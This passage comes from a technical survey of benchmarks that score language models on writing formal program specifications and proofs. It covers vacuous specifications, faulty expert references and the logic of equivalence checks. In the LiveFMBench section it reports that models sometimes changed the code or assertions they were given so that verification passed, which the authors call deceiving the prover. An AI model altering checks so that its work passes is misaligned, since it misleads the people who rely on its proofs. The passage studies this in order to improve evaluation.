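CodeLlama's 100% completeness rate is a selection effect. Completeness is averaged only over verified specifications, and CodeLlama's success rate was 0.1%, or about one program in 700. The other results support this reading. A specification that OpenJML cannot parse will also fail on every mutant, so if failures counted, CodeQwen 1.5, which failed 97.4% of the time, would have a completeness rate near 100% instead of 79.1%. When a better prompt raised CodeLlama's success rate to 5.3%, its completeness fell to 60.3%. *Spec-Harness* (2026) cites the same result in arguing for a different measure of strength.

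For programs with loops, the completeness rate may also credit a specification for the strength of its proof hints. A mutant counts as detected whenever OpenJML returns anything except success, and OpenJML checks the loop invariants along with the other annotations. Suppose a model gives the largest-element function postcondition A, `ensures true`, but also writes all three invariants from the Dafny program above. A mutant that changes `a[k] > m` to `a[k] < m` breaks the invariant that m is at least as large as every element seen so far, so it counts as detected even though the postcondition promises the caller nothing.

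### LiveFMBench: C programs and altered assertions

*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 630 C programs, each with at least one assertion already in the code. The model has to add enough preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in ACSL, Frama-C's specification language, for Frama-C to prove the assertion. The assertion limits how weak the specification can be. For example, if candidate B were the postcondition of a helper function, Frama-C could not use it to prove an assertion that the result occurs in the list.

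Xu and colleagues split the programs by date to limit contamination from training data. The 270 older programs come from GitHub and earlier benchmarks, and the other 360 come from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. They tested open models released up to December 2025.

The models returned whole programs, so they could change the code or the assertion. Xu and colleagues therefore report both how often the result verified and how often it verified with the code and every assertion unchanged.

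| Model, one attempt | Older: verified | Older: verified and unchanged | Newer: verified | Newer: verified and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 44.3% | 34.7% | 20.2% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 43.6% | 30.3% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 37.1% | 34.9% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 30.4% | 27.5% | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.3% |

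On average, the check removed roughly a fifth of the successes, a much larger share than a similar rule removed in DafnyBench.

Xu and colleagues describe such changes as deceiving the prover, but some are harmless. In one case, a model turned a global variable into a macro, which did not affect the result. In another, the original assertion required every element of an array to be 0, and the model's version allowed a 1 at positions above about 16 million. The array had fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two assertions were equivalent. Rejecting these answers is reasonable because the model was not asked to change anything, but the drop of a fifth overstates how many of the proofs were false successes. The check could also miss some false successes, because it compares only code and assertions and would not detect a contradictory precondition that made an assertion trivially provable.

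All the models did worse on the newer programs. Contamination of the older set could explain this, but so could the fact that the newer programs are longer and use more variables. The training data of some tested models may also have included the 2025 competition tasks.

More computation raised scores considerably. With 32 attempts, DeepSeek-R1 solved 90.0% of the older programs and 47.5% of the newer ones. AutoSpec, an agent system that finds the places that need annotations and filters the model's suggestions through the verifier, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's single-attempt score from 30.3% to 60.7% on the older programs and from 4.7% to 22.6% on the newer ones. The most common errors were in loop invariants, so these gains may come more from better proofs than from better descriptions of what the programs should do.

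### Larger C files

Most programs in these benchmarks are short, but *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 C files averaging 456 lines. Most came from open-source projects, including graphics tools and a satellite network simulator. Three doctoral students wrote reference annotations for most of the files and revised them until all three agreed the annotations were strong enough.

Ma and colleagues measure correctness as precision and strength as recall. For precision, they insert each generated annotation into a copy of the file that already has the reference annotations and check whether Frama-C can prove the generated one. The reference annotations supply hints that the model may have left out, so a true postcondition does not fail merely because the model wrote a poor invariant. Recall is the share of reference annotations that the generated ones cover.

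| System, with GPT-5 (August 2025) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpecSyn | 96.7% | 75.9% |
| Preguss | 93.7% | 30.7% |
| Codex | 87.9% | 68.1% |
| SpecGen | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| AutoSpec | 66.9% | 16.5% |

Preguss's precision is nearly as high as SpecSyn's, but its annotations cover less than a third of what the experts wrote. Preguss concentrates on preventing runtime errors such as invalid memory access.

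SpecSyn divides a file into segments and annotates each one after the segments it depends on. It then tests the strength of the annotations on mutants made with 153 kinds of edit, discarding any that compile to the same binary as the original. If the annotations still verify on more than a quarter of the mutants, SpecSyn gives the model one of those mutants and has it write an annotation that rules it out, for up to five rounds. Without this step, recall fell from 75.9% to 63.3%.

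In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether the annotations helped to prove 1,421 target properties, some taken from documentation and tests and others from existing benchmarks. Frama-C proved 1,022 of them with SpecSyn's annotations, 883 with Codex's and 510 with Preguss's. This is a better test than checking whether the annotation itself verifies, because a weak annotation counts only if it helps to prove a property that the model did not choose.

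Beg and colleagues' study shows how misleading proof rates can be without such a target. They compared five ways of annotating 355 C programs: three language models, a Python script that applies fixed rules, and RTE, a Frama-C plugin that adds checks for runtime errors. Each method's score was the share of a program's proof goals that the solvers proved, averaged over the programs. DeepSeek-V3.2's annotations scored about 94%, OLMo 3.1's 83% and GPT-5.2's 82%. One of the two rule-based tools scored 99% and the other about 72%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which.

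Beg and colleagues conclude that rule-based tools are more reliable, but the scores are not directly comparable. Each tool generated its own proof goals, and the models were also asked for postconditions and loop invariants, which are harder to prove than a check against division by zero. The averages also cover different numbers of programs, from 111 to 207 of the 355 depending on the tool and solver. Beg and colleagues note that some of the models' annotations were trivially true, which would raise a score without adding anything to the specification.

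### Verified code with nothing to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, audited programs that a model had written together with their specifications. The audit has three stages, and each applies only to programs that passed the one before:

1. Acceptance: Dafny verifies the program.
2. Binding: at least one `ensures` clause mentions a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file.
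3. Fidelity: the specification captures what the user asked for, as far as tests can tell.

They illustrate the stages with a task to return the maximum of a list. A specification file defines a predicate `MaxCorrect`, but if the method has no `ensures` clause, Dafny accepts the method without using the predicate, and the program fails at binding. If the `ensures` clause includes `MaxCorrect`, but the predicate requires only that the result be at least 0, a method that returns 0 for [5,3,7] passes binding but fails at fidelity.

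The audit was applied to an existing pipeline that writes programs in Dafny and translates them to Python, using Claude Opus 4.7 and ten samples per problem.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that verified | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those that verified, samples that passed binding | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

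On HumanEval, almost 95% of the "verified" programs had specifications that did not constrain their results. Dafny still proved that these programs terminate and do not read outside an array. The missing constraints are largely due to the pipeline's prompt, whose worked example has no postcondition. The example instead lists expected outputs in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues attribute the misleading 99.1% to the metric, not the pipeline.

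The middle row is better evidence of vacuity than the last. Binding checks where the specification is written. Candidate C, as written in the Dafny program above, would fail this check because its clauses don't refer to a separately defined predicate, but a predicate defined as `true` would pass. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Their own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails the binding check. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% of its 1,080 fully verified samples and 14.8% of its 1,545 still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely explanation, though errors in the Dafny-to-Rust translation or in the tests could also contribute.

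A sample could verify and pass the hidden tests but still have a poor specification. On the larger set, 1,316 samples did both, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed a stricter evaluation that checks the precondition and runs the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Since the code had already passed the tests, most of the failures probably came from the specifications. In these cases, a user would get working code, but the proof would guarantee less than it appeared to.

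### VeriCodeBench: coverage and proof together

VeriCodeBench, by Qian and colleagues, combines both requirements in a single score. It has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives an English requirement and a function header, writes a specification, and then writes code that must verify against it. The model can repair the code afterwards but not the specification.

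For each problem, the researchers wrote a list of target obligations that the specification should contain. A solver checks whether the generated specification covers each one:

- A target postcondition is covered if some combination of the generated clauses implies it.
- A target precondition is covered if it implies some combination of the generated clauses.

The direction is reversed for preconditions because a generated precondition should not demand more than the target does. A problem counts as a joint success only if the code verifies and every target is covered.

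For the largest-element function, the targets could be that the list is non-empty, that m is at least as large as every element, and that m occurs in the list. With the right precondition, A covers one target, B covers two, and C covers all three and verifies. D also covers all three, but no code can satisfy it, so only C passes under the joint score.

But the rule for preconditions has a gap. Suppose a model writes D and adds a separate clause requiring the elements to be different. The code now verifies. The target precondition is still covered, because the search needs only one suitable clause and "the list is non-empty" qualifies. The extra clause carries no penalty, so this specification would count as a joint success even though it excludes valid lists.

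The table gives each model's average over the four languages when it writes one specification and one program, with no repair.

| Model (September 2026) | Code verified | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 80.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 63.5% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.5% | 29.3% |

On average, 71% of the programs verified but only 44% were joint successes. The gap was widest in C, where 56% verified and 17% were joint successes.

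Asking for better specifications could lower the verification rate. In one variant, the model first listed the constraints in the requirement and then translated them into a specification. Kimi's coverage in Rust rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of its programs that verified fell from 91 to 60. Qian and colleagues suggest that the fuller specifications were harder to prove, though some may also have been needlessly complicated or too strict. Averaged over models and languages, the share of programs that verified fell from 71% to 66%. Adding rounds of code repair raised it to 76%, although Kimi's count in Rust stayed at 60. With both constraint listing and code repair, Claude's joint success reached 65.5%.

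They also gave the models expert-written specifications in place of their own, which usually raised the verification rate. Kimi's rate in Rust did not change, with 91 of its 100 programs verified using its own specifications and 91 using the experts'. But only 57 of the 91 programs verified with Kimi's own specifications were joint successes. The other 34 had verified against specifications that left out part of the requirement, which the verification rates alone would not have shown.

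## Comparison with a reference specification

VeriCodeBench checks a generated specification against a list of obligations written in advance. Other benchmarks compare the whole specification with a reference specification, usually written by an expert. If the reference is correct, this comparison can expose both a specification that is too weak, such as A, and one that is too strong, such as D.

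Comparing the two texts would not work, because the same condition can be written in many ways. Candidate C could also read "some position holds m, and no position holds anything larger", or `m == max(a)`. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about adding two integers, x and y. The reference requires the result minus x minus y to be 0, and a model wrote the equivalent condition that the result equals x + y.

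A small textual difference can also change a specification's meaning. Ye and colleagues describe a function that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. The reference precondition allows k to equal the number of distinct values, but the one o4-mini wrote requires k to be less than that number, which excludes valid inputs.

### Two implications

A logical comparison tests whether each specification implies the other. Write P and Q for the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ for the generated ones. In VERINA, Ye and colleagues require four implications to hold for every input x and output y:

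| | Acceptance | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | P′(x) ⇒ P(x) |
| Postcondition | P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) | P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) |

These are the inclusions I ⊆ S and S ⊆ I, with the reference standing in for the user's intention I. With C as the reference postcondition, the results are:

| Generated postcondition | C implies it | It implies C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
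| A: true | yes | no | too weak |
| B: m is at least every element | yes | no | too weak |
| C in other words | yes | yes | equivalent |
| D: B, and m occurs exactly once | no | yes | too strong |
| m occurs exactly once | no | no | both faults |

When a prover establishes only one implication, the other may be false, or true but too hard for the prover. A counterexample shows that it is false. For example, B allows the output 6 for [2,5,3] and C does not, so B does not imply C. Without a proof or a counterexample, the comparison is undecided. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* objects to benchmarks that require a full equivalence proof, since a low score may reflect poor proving instead of poor specifications.

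### CLEVER: an equivalence proof for every problem

CLEVER makes that demand. Thakur and colleagues adapted 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems to Lean, an interactive prover. In Lean, a person or a model writes the steps of a proof and Lean checks them, whereas Dafny mostly searches for the proof itself. Each problem has four steps:

1. The model writes a specification from the English description.
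2. It proves that this specification is equivalent to a reference that it could not see in step 1.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program meets the reference.

A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs. In 2025 tests, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 had ten minutes per problem. Between 71% and 87% of their specifications compiled, depending on the set-up. The best set-up, GPT-4o with a proof-search agent, proved equivalence for 3 of the 161 problems. The only problem that any set-up solved from start to finish was the addition of two integers.

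Thakur and colleagues wrote the references so that Lean cannot run them, because a runnable specification can reveal the program. If the reference for the largest-element function were `m == max(a)`, a model could copy `max(a)` into its code, and the proof would need little more than unfolding the definitions. Their own example is the Fibonacci sequence, for which a runnable specification says that the program's value at n + 2 is the sum of its values at n and n + 1. That is already a recursive program. The non-runnable version defines a relation by rules: 0 is paired with 0, 1 with 1, and two neighbouring pairs determine the next. Lean cannot execute this relation, so the model still has to write a function and prove that its values fit the rules.

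Rewriting a specification to hide the program can also damage it. Thakur and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that should return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. The runnable version says just that. The other version consists of four implications:

- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
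- If the sum exceeds w, the result is false.

The last two repeat the first two in reverse, and nothing requires the result to be true, so a function that always returns false meets this specification. CLEVER includes a complete proof that correct code for this problem meets the specification, but such a proof cannot show that the specification also admits wrong code.

### VERINA: a proof attempt, then tests

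VERINA has 189 Lean problems, each with a description, a reference program, a reference specification and tests. The model under test does not have to prove anything about its specification. An evaluator checks each of the four implications in stages:

1. A language model tries to prove the implication for all inputs.
2. If that settles nothing, the evaluator inserts the values from each test and asks Lean to decide the resulting statement.
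3. If Lean cannot decide it, a property-based testing tool looks for a counterexample by trying up to 1,000 random values for any variables that remain, such as those in a further "for all".
4. If the tool cannot handle the statement either, the verdict is "unknown".

Ye and colleagues measured how often the first stage succeeded with two models from 2025. The prover confirmed both acceptance and rejection for fewer than 4% of the specifications:

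| Outcome | Specifications by o4-mini | Specifications by Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| Proved, with o4-mini as the prover | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Proved, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the prover | 1.6% | 2.6% |

VERINA's published scores therefore come almost entirely from tests. The best of the ten models in the original study was the April 2025 version of o3, which scored 52.3% on a single attempt. Postconditions were harder for it than preconditions. Its preconditions passed the acceptance check 89% of the time and the rejection check 82% of the time, while its postconditions passed them 57% and 60% of the time.

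Complicated specifications are harder to grade. One postcondition, for the length of the longest increasing subsequence, contained a condition on every possible list of integers, so random sampling could not settle whether it held. When tested for acceptance, 21% of Claude Opus 4's postconditions were graded "unknown", compared with 1% for GPT-4o-mini, most of whose postconditions did not compile. Ye and colleagues show this uncertainty with error bars, which run from the score with unknown cases counted as failures to the score with them counted as passes.

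They also inspected 20 specifications that had passed the tests but had no proof, and the tests were right about all of them. That sample was too small and too early to show how reliable the tests would be with newer models. The original suite averages about 13 wrong outputs per problem but fewer than one invalid input, so for many problems a precondition that accepts every input would pass.

*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu et al., 2026) built a much larger test suite by collecting specifications from several models and having GPT-5.3-Codex write programs that satisfied a flawed specification but returned the wrong output. Those outputs became new tests, giving an average of 1,114 wrong outputs and 119 invalid inputs per problem. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% on the original tests and 44.4% on the new ones, a drop equivalent to 46 of the 189 problems. *VeriScale* treats any output that differs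 from the reference program's as wrong, so part of this drop may be undeserved for problems with several right answers. Most of it probably reflects weak specifications that the original tests missed.

A proof of the rejection implication would have ruled out all such cases, and provers are now much better at finding these proofs. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) used LeetProof, a system that ran mainly on GPT-5.2, to generate specifications for 188 of VERINA's problems. They compared each specification with its reference using Aristotle, an AI prover for Lean, and manually examined the cases where they could not establish equivalence.

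| Result (April 2026) | Problems |
|---|---|
| Logically equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Reference at fault | 16 |
| Preconditions differ, both defensible | 14 |
| Description ambiguous | 3 |
| Generated postcondition too strict | 2 |
| Generated specification wrong | 3 |

The first row covers 80% of the problems. Feng and colleagues give LeetProof's accuracy as 97.4%, counting only the last five cases as errors. They were judging their own system, but Ye and colleagues acknowledged and corrected 15 of the 16 faulty references.

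### The audit of CLEVER

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found far more faults in CLEVER. They gave all 161 problems to three agent systems: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. The agents could read Lean's error messages, search its libraries and revise their proofs. Each attempt had a time limit of one hour, or four hours for Kimi, which ran on slower hardware.

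An agent that could not prove equivalence had to report that it had failed, that one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the description. It had to support either of the last two with an argument or counterexample. From Claude's reports, Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 references were faulty. In 13 other problems the reference was sound, but the description also supported a different reading. Four problems, two of them already counted above, had defects elsewhere that made the programming task infeasible. One of these required a proof that depended on the Collatz conjecture. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted all of these findings and are correcting the benchmark.

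For each system, the table gives the number of problems with at least one valid specification and the number with at least one specification that Lean accepted as equivalent to the reference. Claude had three runs, each with a different prompt, and the other systems had two. The last two columns cover only the 80 problems whose references and helper definitions the audit found sound.

| System (2026) | Judged valid, of 161 | Accepted, of 161 | Judged valid, of 80 | Accepted, of 80 |
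|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) | 78 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) | 73 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) | 63 | 44 |

A fresh instance of the model that wrote each specification compared it with the reference. The specification counted as valid if this instance proved the two equivalent, called both readings defensible, or found fault only with the reference. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's output and found its reasoning reliable, but the outside review covered the references and not the generated specifications. A model can easily miss its own misreading, as Codex did in Verus-SpecGym, so the 98.8% is much weaker evidence than the count of 80 faulty references.

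That count has good support beyond the review. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose reports were not used in the review, reported a fault in the benchmark's fixed specification or its helper code in 77 of the 81 problems where Claude found one. The 81 include one problem beyond that count, which has a sound reference but a faulty helper. Sosso and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff precedes CLEVER's release, on a random sample of 16 problems. The model reported faults in seven of the nine flawed references and none of the seven sound ones. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation in any case, because a model that remembered the references would tend to repeat their mistakes and get credit for a match.

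The audit is also relevant to the objection that equivalence proofs mainly test proving ability. In Claude's first run, 59 specifications matched their reference and only four attempts ran out of time. Claude attributed 66 of the other 98 to faults in the reference, 22 to a second reading, and ten to faults in its own specification. For this model, proof difficulty explains very little of the low score. This conclusion does not extend to the original 2025 results, because those models had ten minutes and weaker tools.

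### How expert references go wrong

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 had errors that came from writing the condition in Lean. In the most common of these, with 15 references, the writer joined two conditions in the wrong way, typically with "and" where "implies" was right. A CLEVER specification is a single statement, so any restriction on the input has to go inside it. For the largest-element function, the two versions would be:

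```
a ≠ [] → C(a, m)     right
a ≠ [] ∧ C(a, m)     wrong
```

A specification can require a condition C only when the input list is non-empty. If it instead requires the list itself to be non-empty, it is false for every output when the list is empty, so no program can meet it on all inputs. One CLEVER reference specification has this fault in a problem about remainders. It requires the divisor to be positive, so no program can satisfy it when the divisor is 0.

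Missing brackets spoiled another 12. Suppose someone wants the result to be 0 for an empty list and to satisfy C otherwise, and writes:

```
a = [] → m = 0 ∧ a ≠ [] → C(a, m)
```

Lean groups "and" more tightly than the arrows, so the line means that C holds if the list is empty, m is 0, and the list is not empty. The list can't be both empty and not empty, so the statement is always true and amounts to candidate A. At least one CLEVER reference fails in the same way, with contradictory conditions on the length of a list.

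The largest group, 21 references, misstated the task. One replaced the median of an even-length list with the midpoint between two extremes, one asked for the smallest prime instead of the largest, and one specified decryption where the description asked for encryption. Claude, by contrast, most often left out a constraint and rarely made errors in Lean's notation.

Proving programs correct would not have exposed every fault in the references. Claude proved an implementation correct against 34 of the flawed references, and succeeded more often when the fault made the reference weaker.

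Feng and colleagues also searched both benchmarks for defects using tests alone. For each test case, they checked that the reference accepts the input, allows the expected output and allows no other output. These tests flagged 13 references in VERINA, and the comparison with Aristotle brought the total to 16. In CLEVER, the tests flagged 18 problems, one of them for a faulty implementation.

| Benchmark | Postcondition too weak | Postcondition wrong or possibly wrong | Faulty implementation | Total |
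|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (189 problems) | 12 | 4 | – | 16 (8.5%) |
| CLEVER (161 problems) | 16 | 1 | 1 | 18 (11.2%) |

The audit found 80 faulty references in CLEVER, over four times as many as the 18 found by the tests. The tests use the benchmark's own test cases, so a reference that is impossible to satisfy for an empty list passes unless one of those cases includes an empty list. Fourteen of the 18 problems also appear among the audit's 80. Two others appear among the 13 with a second defensible reading. In both, the reference lets the program return the right items in any order. Feng and colleagues call that too weak, because their test counts a reference as defective if it accepts more than one output for the same input. Sosso and colleagues call it a fair reading of a description that does not mention order. The benchmark's makers accepted both lists, so the number of faulty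 references depends partly on how strictly one reads the English.

### More than one defensible reading

A good specification can fail the comparison. For the largest-element function, suppose the reference requires C for non-empty lists and allows any result for an empty list. A model writes a specification that also requires C for non-empty lists but adds that the result for an empty list is 0. Many programmers would make that choice, and a description that never mentions empty lists does not rule it out. But a program that returns −1 for an empty list satisfies the reference and violates the model's specification, so the two specifications are not equivalent.

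VERINA's comparison fails at a different point, the precondition, because the model's version admits the empty list and the reference excludes it. The extra rule does not affect the postcondition comparison, which covers only inputs that the reference admits. Feng and colleagues put 14 of their 188 comparisons in this class and counted them as correct.

In the audit, about half of the differences between defensible readings concerned unusual inputs of this sort. Others concerned the output, as in a CLEVER problem where the task is to find a root of a polynomial. Every model that attempted it required an exact root, while the reference accepts an approximate one within a tolerance that is missing from the description.

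Sosso and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the prompt. They first added general advice on handling edge cases, along with example inputs and tests. Claude's valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but the number that matched the reference fell from 59 to 56. They then took the problems Claude had not matched with this advice and asked it for every admissible reading of each, up to four. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, but only 15 of them, covering 11 problems, matched the reference.

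Relaxing the rule to require only that a specification imply the reference would not help much. A benchmark would then accept the version with 0 for the empty list, but it would also accept D, which implies C and is plainly wrong. Logic alone cannot separate a harmless extra requirement from a harmful one, because the difference depends on what the user wants. Sosso and colleagues recommend resolving the ambiguity before scoring, by making the description more precise or by having a model point out the competing readings until only one is left.

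### When two impossible specifications count as equivalent

CLEVER's equivalence statement has a flaw of its own. Write R(f, x) if program f meets the reference on input x, and S(f, x) if it meets the generated specification there. The model has to prove that, for every program f,

(R(f, x) for all x) ⇔ (S(f, x) for all x)

Each side is a claim about all inputs. If no program can satisfy the reference specification on every input, the left side is false for every f. If no program can satisfy the generated specification on every input either, the right side is also false for every f, and the two specifications count as equivalent regardless of their content.

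With D as the reference, suppose a generated specification requires m to occur in the list and to be larger than every element, including itself. No program meets D on every non-empty list, because no output satisfies it for [3,1,3], and no program meets the generated specification on any list. CLEVER's statement therefore holds, even though D allows the output 5 for [2,5,3] and the generated specification allows no output. With a reference like D, the statement holds for every impossible specification and fails for every correct one. Claude proved two empty equivalences of this kind during the audit.

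The repair that Sosso and colleagues propose is to compare the specifications one input at a time. For every program f and every input x,

R(f, x) ⇔ S(f, x)

A program that returns 5 for [2,5,3] now distinguishes the two specifications. This version agrees with the original statement for specifications that mention only the output on the current input, if each specification permits at least one output for every input. Suppose the reference allows some output y on an input x, but the generated specification forbids it. A program that returns y on x and a reference-allowed output on every other input meets the reference and violates the generated specification, so the original statement fails as well.

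The repair is too strict for specifications that refer to the program's outputs on other inputs. For example, a recurrence and a direct definition of the Fibonacci numbers describe the same function, but they would fail the input-by-input comparison. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the recurrence at n = 2, since 0 = 0 + 0, but violates the direct definition, which requires 1. Sosso and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem by keeping the original statement and also requiring a program with a proof that it meets each specification, so two impossible specifications could never pass.

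### What a reference is worth

Despite these faults, a proof of equivalence to a reference covers every input and holds the model to a specification it did not write. Tests check only chosen inputs, and a verifier lets a model that writes the specification choose its own target. The drop in GPT-5.5's score on VERINA gives some idea of how much a test suite can miss.

A benchmark needs a reference specification to grade a generated one, and both CLEVER and VERINA rely on references. Ye and colleagues object that CLEVER's method has little practical value, because a developer who already has a correct specification would simply use it. That is true of developers, but it isn't a reason to avoid the method in a benchmark.

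The time needed to write and review references is a more serious objection. Each CLEVER reference took about 25 minutes to write and 15 to review, or more than 100 hours for the whole set. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* reports several person-weeks of expert work for 164 references in Rocq, another interactive prover, and warns that such references can carry their writers' biases. Half of CLEVER's references still had faults after review, so having a second person check them is not enough.

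The faults can be repaired, and the comparison is a good way to find them. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the expert's specification on 65 of the 80 problems with sound references, or 81%. That score is more informative than 67 of 161, although it covers only short, self-contained functions. Such a high score also means a corrected CLEVER would leave limited room to distinguish the strongest models of late 2026.

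Benchmark makers can let models report faulty tasks during testing. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software repositories, an agent can submit a machine-checked proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, that a set of specifications is inconsistent, or that the reference program violates the specifications. A faulty task then need not count as the agent's failure. This would catch a reference such as D, or one with "and" in place of "implies", but not one such as B, which the correct program satisfies.

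## Testing a specification's strength without a reference

Expert references take weeks to write, and half of CLEVER's were faulty even after review. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of a specification's strength that is easier to obtain. They test the specification on individual outputs inside a prover, check whether it allows only one output per input, compare it with something a model generated separately, or use a model to judge it.

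### Symbolic tests

Endres and colleagues ran each postcondition on test data, but a computer cannot check a condition about every integer by running it. In 2024, Lahiri proposed giving the test to a verifier, which tries to prove that the postcondition holds for a given input and output. This symbolic test can handle unbounded conditions because the verifier does not have to check each case.

Bakšys and colleagues build such tests into ATLAS. They write each one as a lemma, a statement for Dafny to prove. Here are three lemmas for candidate B and the input [2,5,3], whose correct output is 5:

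```
lemma Accepts(a: seq<int>, m: int)
  requires a == [2,5,3] && m == 5
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{ }

lemma AcceptsWrong(a: seq<int>, m: int)
  requires a == [2,5,3] && m == 6
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{ }

lemma OnlyOutput(a: seq<int>, m: int)
  requires a == [2,5,3] && m != 5
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures false
{ }
```

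A proof of `Accepts` shows that B allows the correct output. A proof of `AcceptsWrong` shows that B also allows the wrong output 6. `OnlyOutput` assumes that B holds for some output other than 5, and Dafny must derive a contradiction to prove it. No contradiction exists, because m = 6 satisfies every assumption. With C in place of B, `AcceptsWrong` is false and `OnlyOutput` is true, because 5 is the only element that is at least as large as all the others.

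Bakšys and colleagues needed a test of strength because their pipeline kept weakening its postconditions as it repaired errors. An `OnlyOutput` lemma covers every wrong output at once, but Dafny often could not prove these lemmas unaided, so the team added `AcceptsWrong` lemmas, for which a language model picks the wrong outputs. A model judge uses the lemma results to advise on the next draft. This improves the specifications but does not guarantee that all 2,751 programs ATLAS produced have strong ones.

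Lahiri turns the idea into a score. For each test, he changes the correct output in up to five ways, for example by flipping a Boolean, adding a random number to an integer or dropping an element from an array. The score is the share of changed outputs for which the proof fails. He applied it to Dafny specifications that human reviewers had labelled. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below. One exception was the incomplete specification for the elements common to two arrays, which scored 0.6. The tests also exposed mistakes in the dataset, such as giving 25 as the cube of 5.

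These results cover only 64 of the 153 specifications. Lahiri's script could not read some of the Dafny files, and in other cases Dafny could not prove that a correct specification accepted the correct output. The agreement with human labels therefore applies to the specifications that were easiest to check.

### Why an unproved lemma is not a verdict

A proved lemma is true, but an unproved one may be false or merely too hard for the solver. Lahiri's examples show how easily the solver fails to prove true statements. To confirm that 97 is prime, it has to consider every possible divisor up to 96. To count the true values in an array with a recursive function, it has to unfold the definition once per element, but Dafny limits the number of unfoldings. Either problem can make a correct specification fail its acceptance tests.

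With changed outputs, if Dafny fails to prove `AcceptsWrong` when it is true, a weak specification gets credit for ruling out an output that it allows. Lahiri reduces this risk by scoring a specification only after Dafny has proved that it accepts all the correct outputs. The two proofs differ in a single value, so he expects a solver that completed the first to complete the second if the statement is true. He calls this a conjecture, and it is reasonable, but the accuracy of the score depends on it.

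*Spec-Harness* avoids the conjecture. For each test, its evaluator uses OpenJML to try to prove the condition and, separately, its negation. For C and the output 6, the negation is easy to prove because 6 is not in the list. If neither proof succeeds within five minutes, the test is undecided and is excluded from the score.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* includes a variant in which a language model writes a Rocq proof that a specification holds on a test case. A failed proof can mean either that the specification doesn't hold or that the model is poor at writing proofs.

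### Spec-Harness: four scores for Java

The evaluator replaces the body of a Java method with fixed inputs and outputs, so OpenJML does not have to analyze loops. It gives the precondition and the postcondition separate scores for acceptance and rejection. The test outputs come from running the reference implementation, and an input counts as invalid if that implementation fails on it. The evaluator therefore needs correct code but not a reference specification.

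In October 2026, researchers scored 14,934 specifications that OpenJML had verified. The specifications came from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two older tools. A specification counted as adequate if its postcondition accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the incorrect ones. Only 35.6% were adequate, and 22.7% had no postcondition.

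Verification and adequacy rates differed most for Houdini, one of the older tools, which starts with many candidate conditions from templates and removes those that the verifier disproves. It verified 94.2% of the methods in SpecGenBench, more than any model, but only 2% had adequate specifications. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones remain and together exclude every input. Among Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that ruled out every valid test input.

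FormalBench's completeness rate is the share of mutants that no longer verify. On 55 specifications with both measures, this rate correlated more strongly with human ratings of completeness than the new rejection score did (0.72 against 0.45). But only 27% of its detections came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant's behaviour. The rest came from timeouts and other failed proofs in the changed code. The rate can therefore rank specifications fairly well without identifying what a developer should fix.

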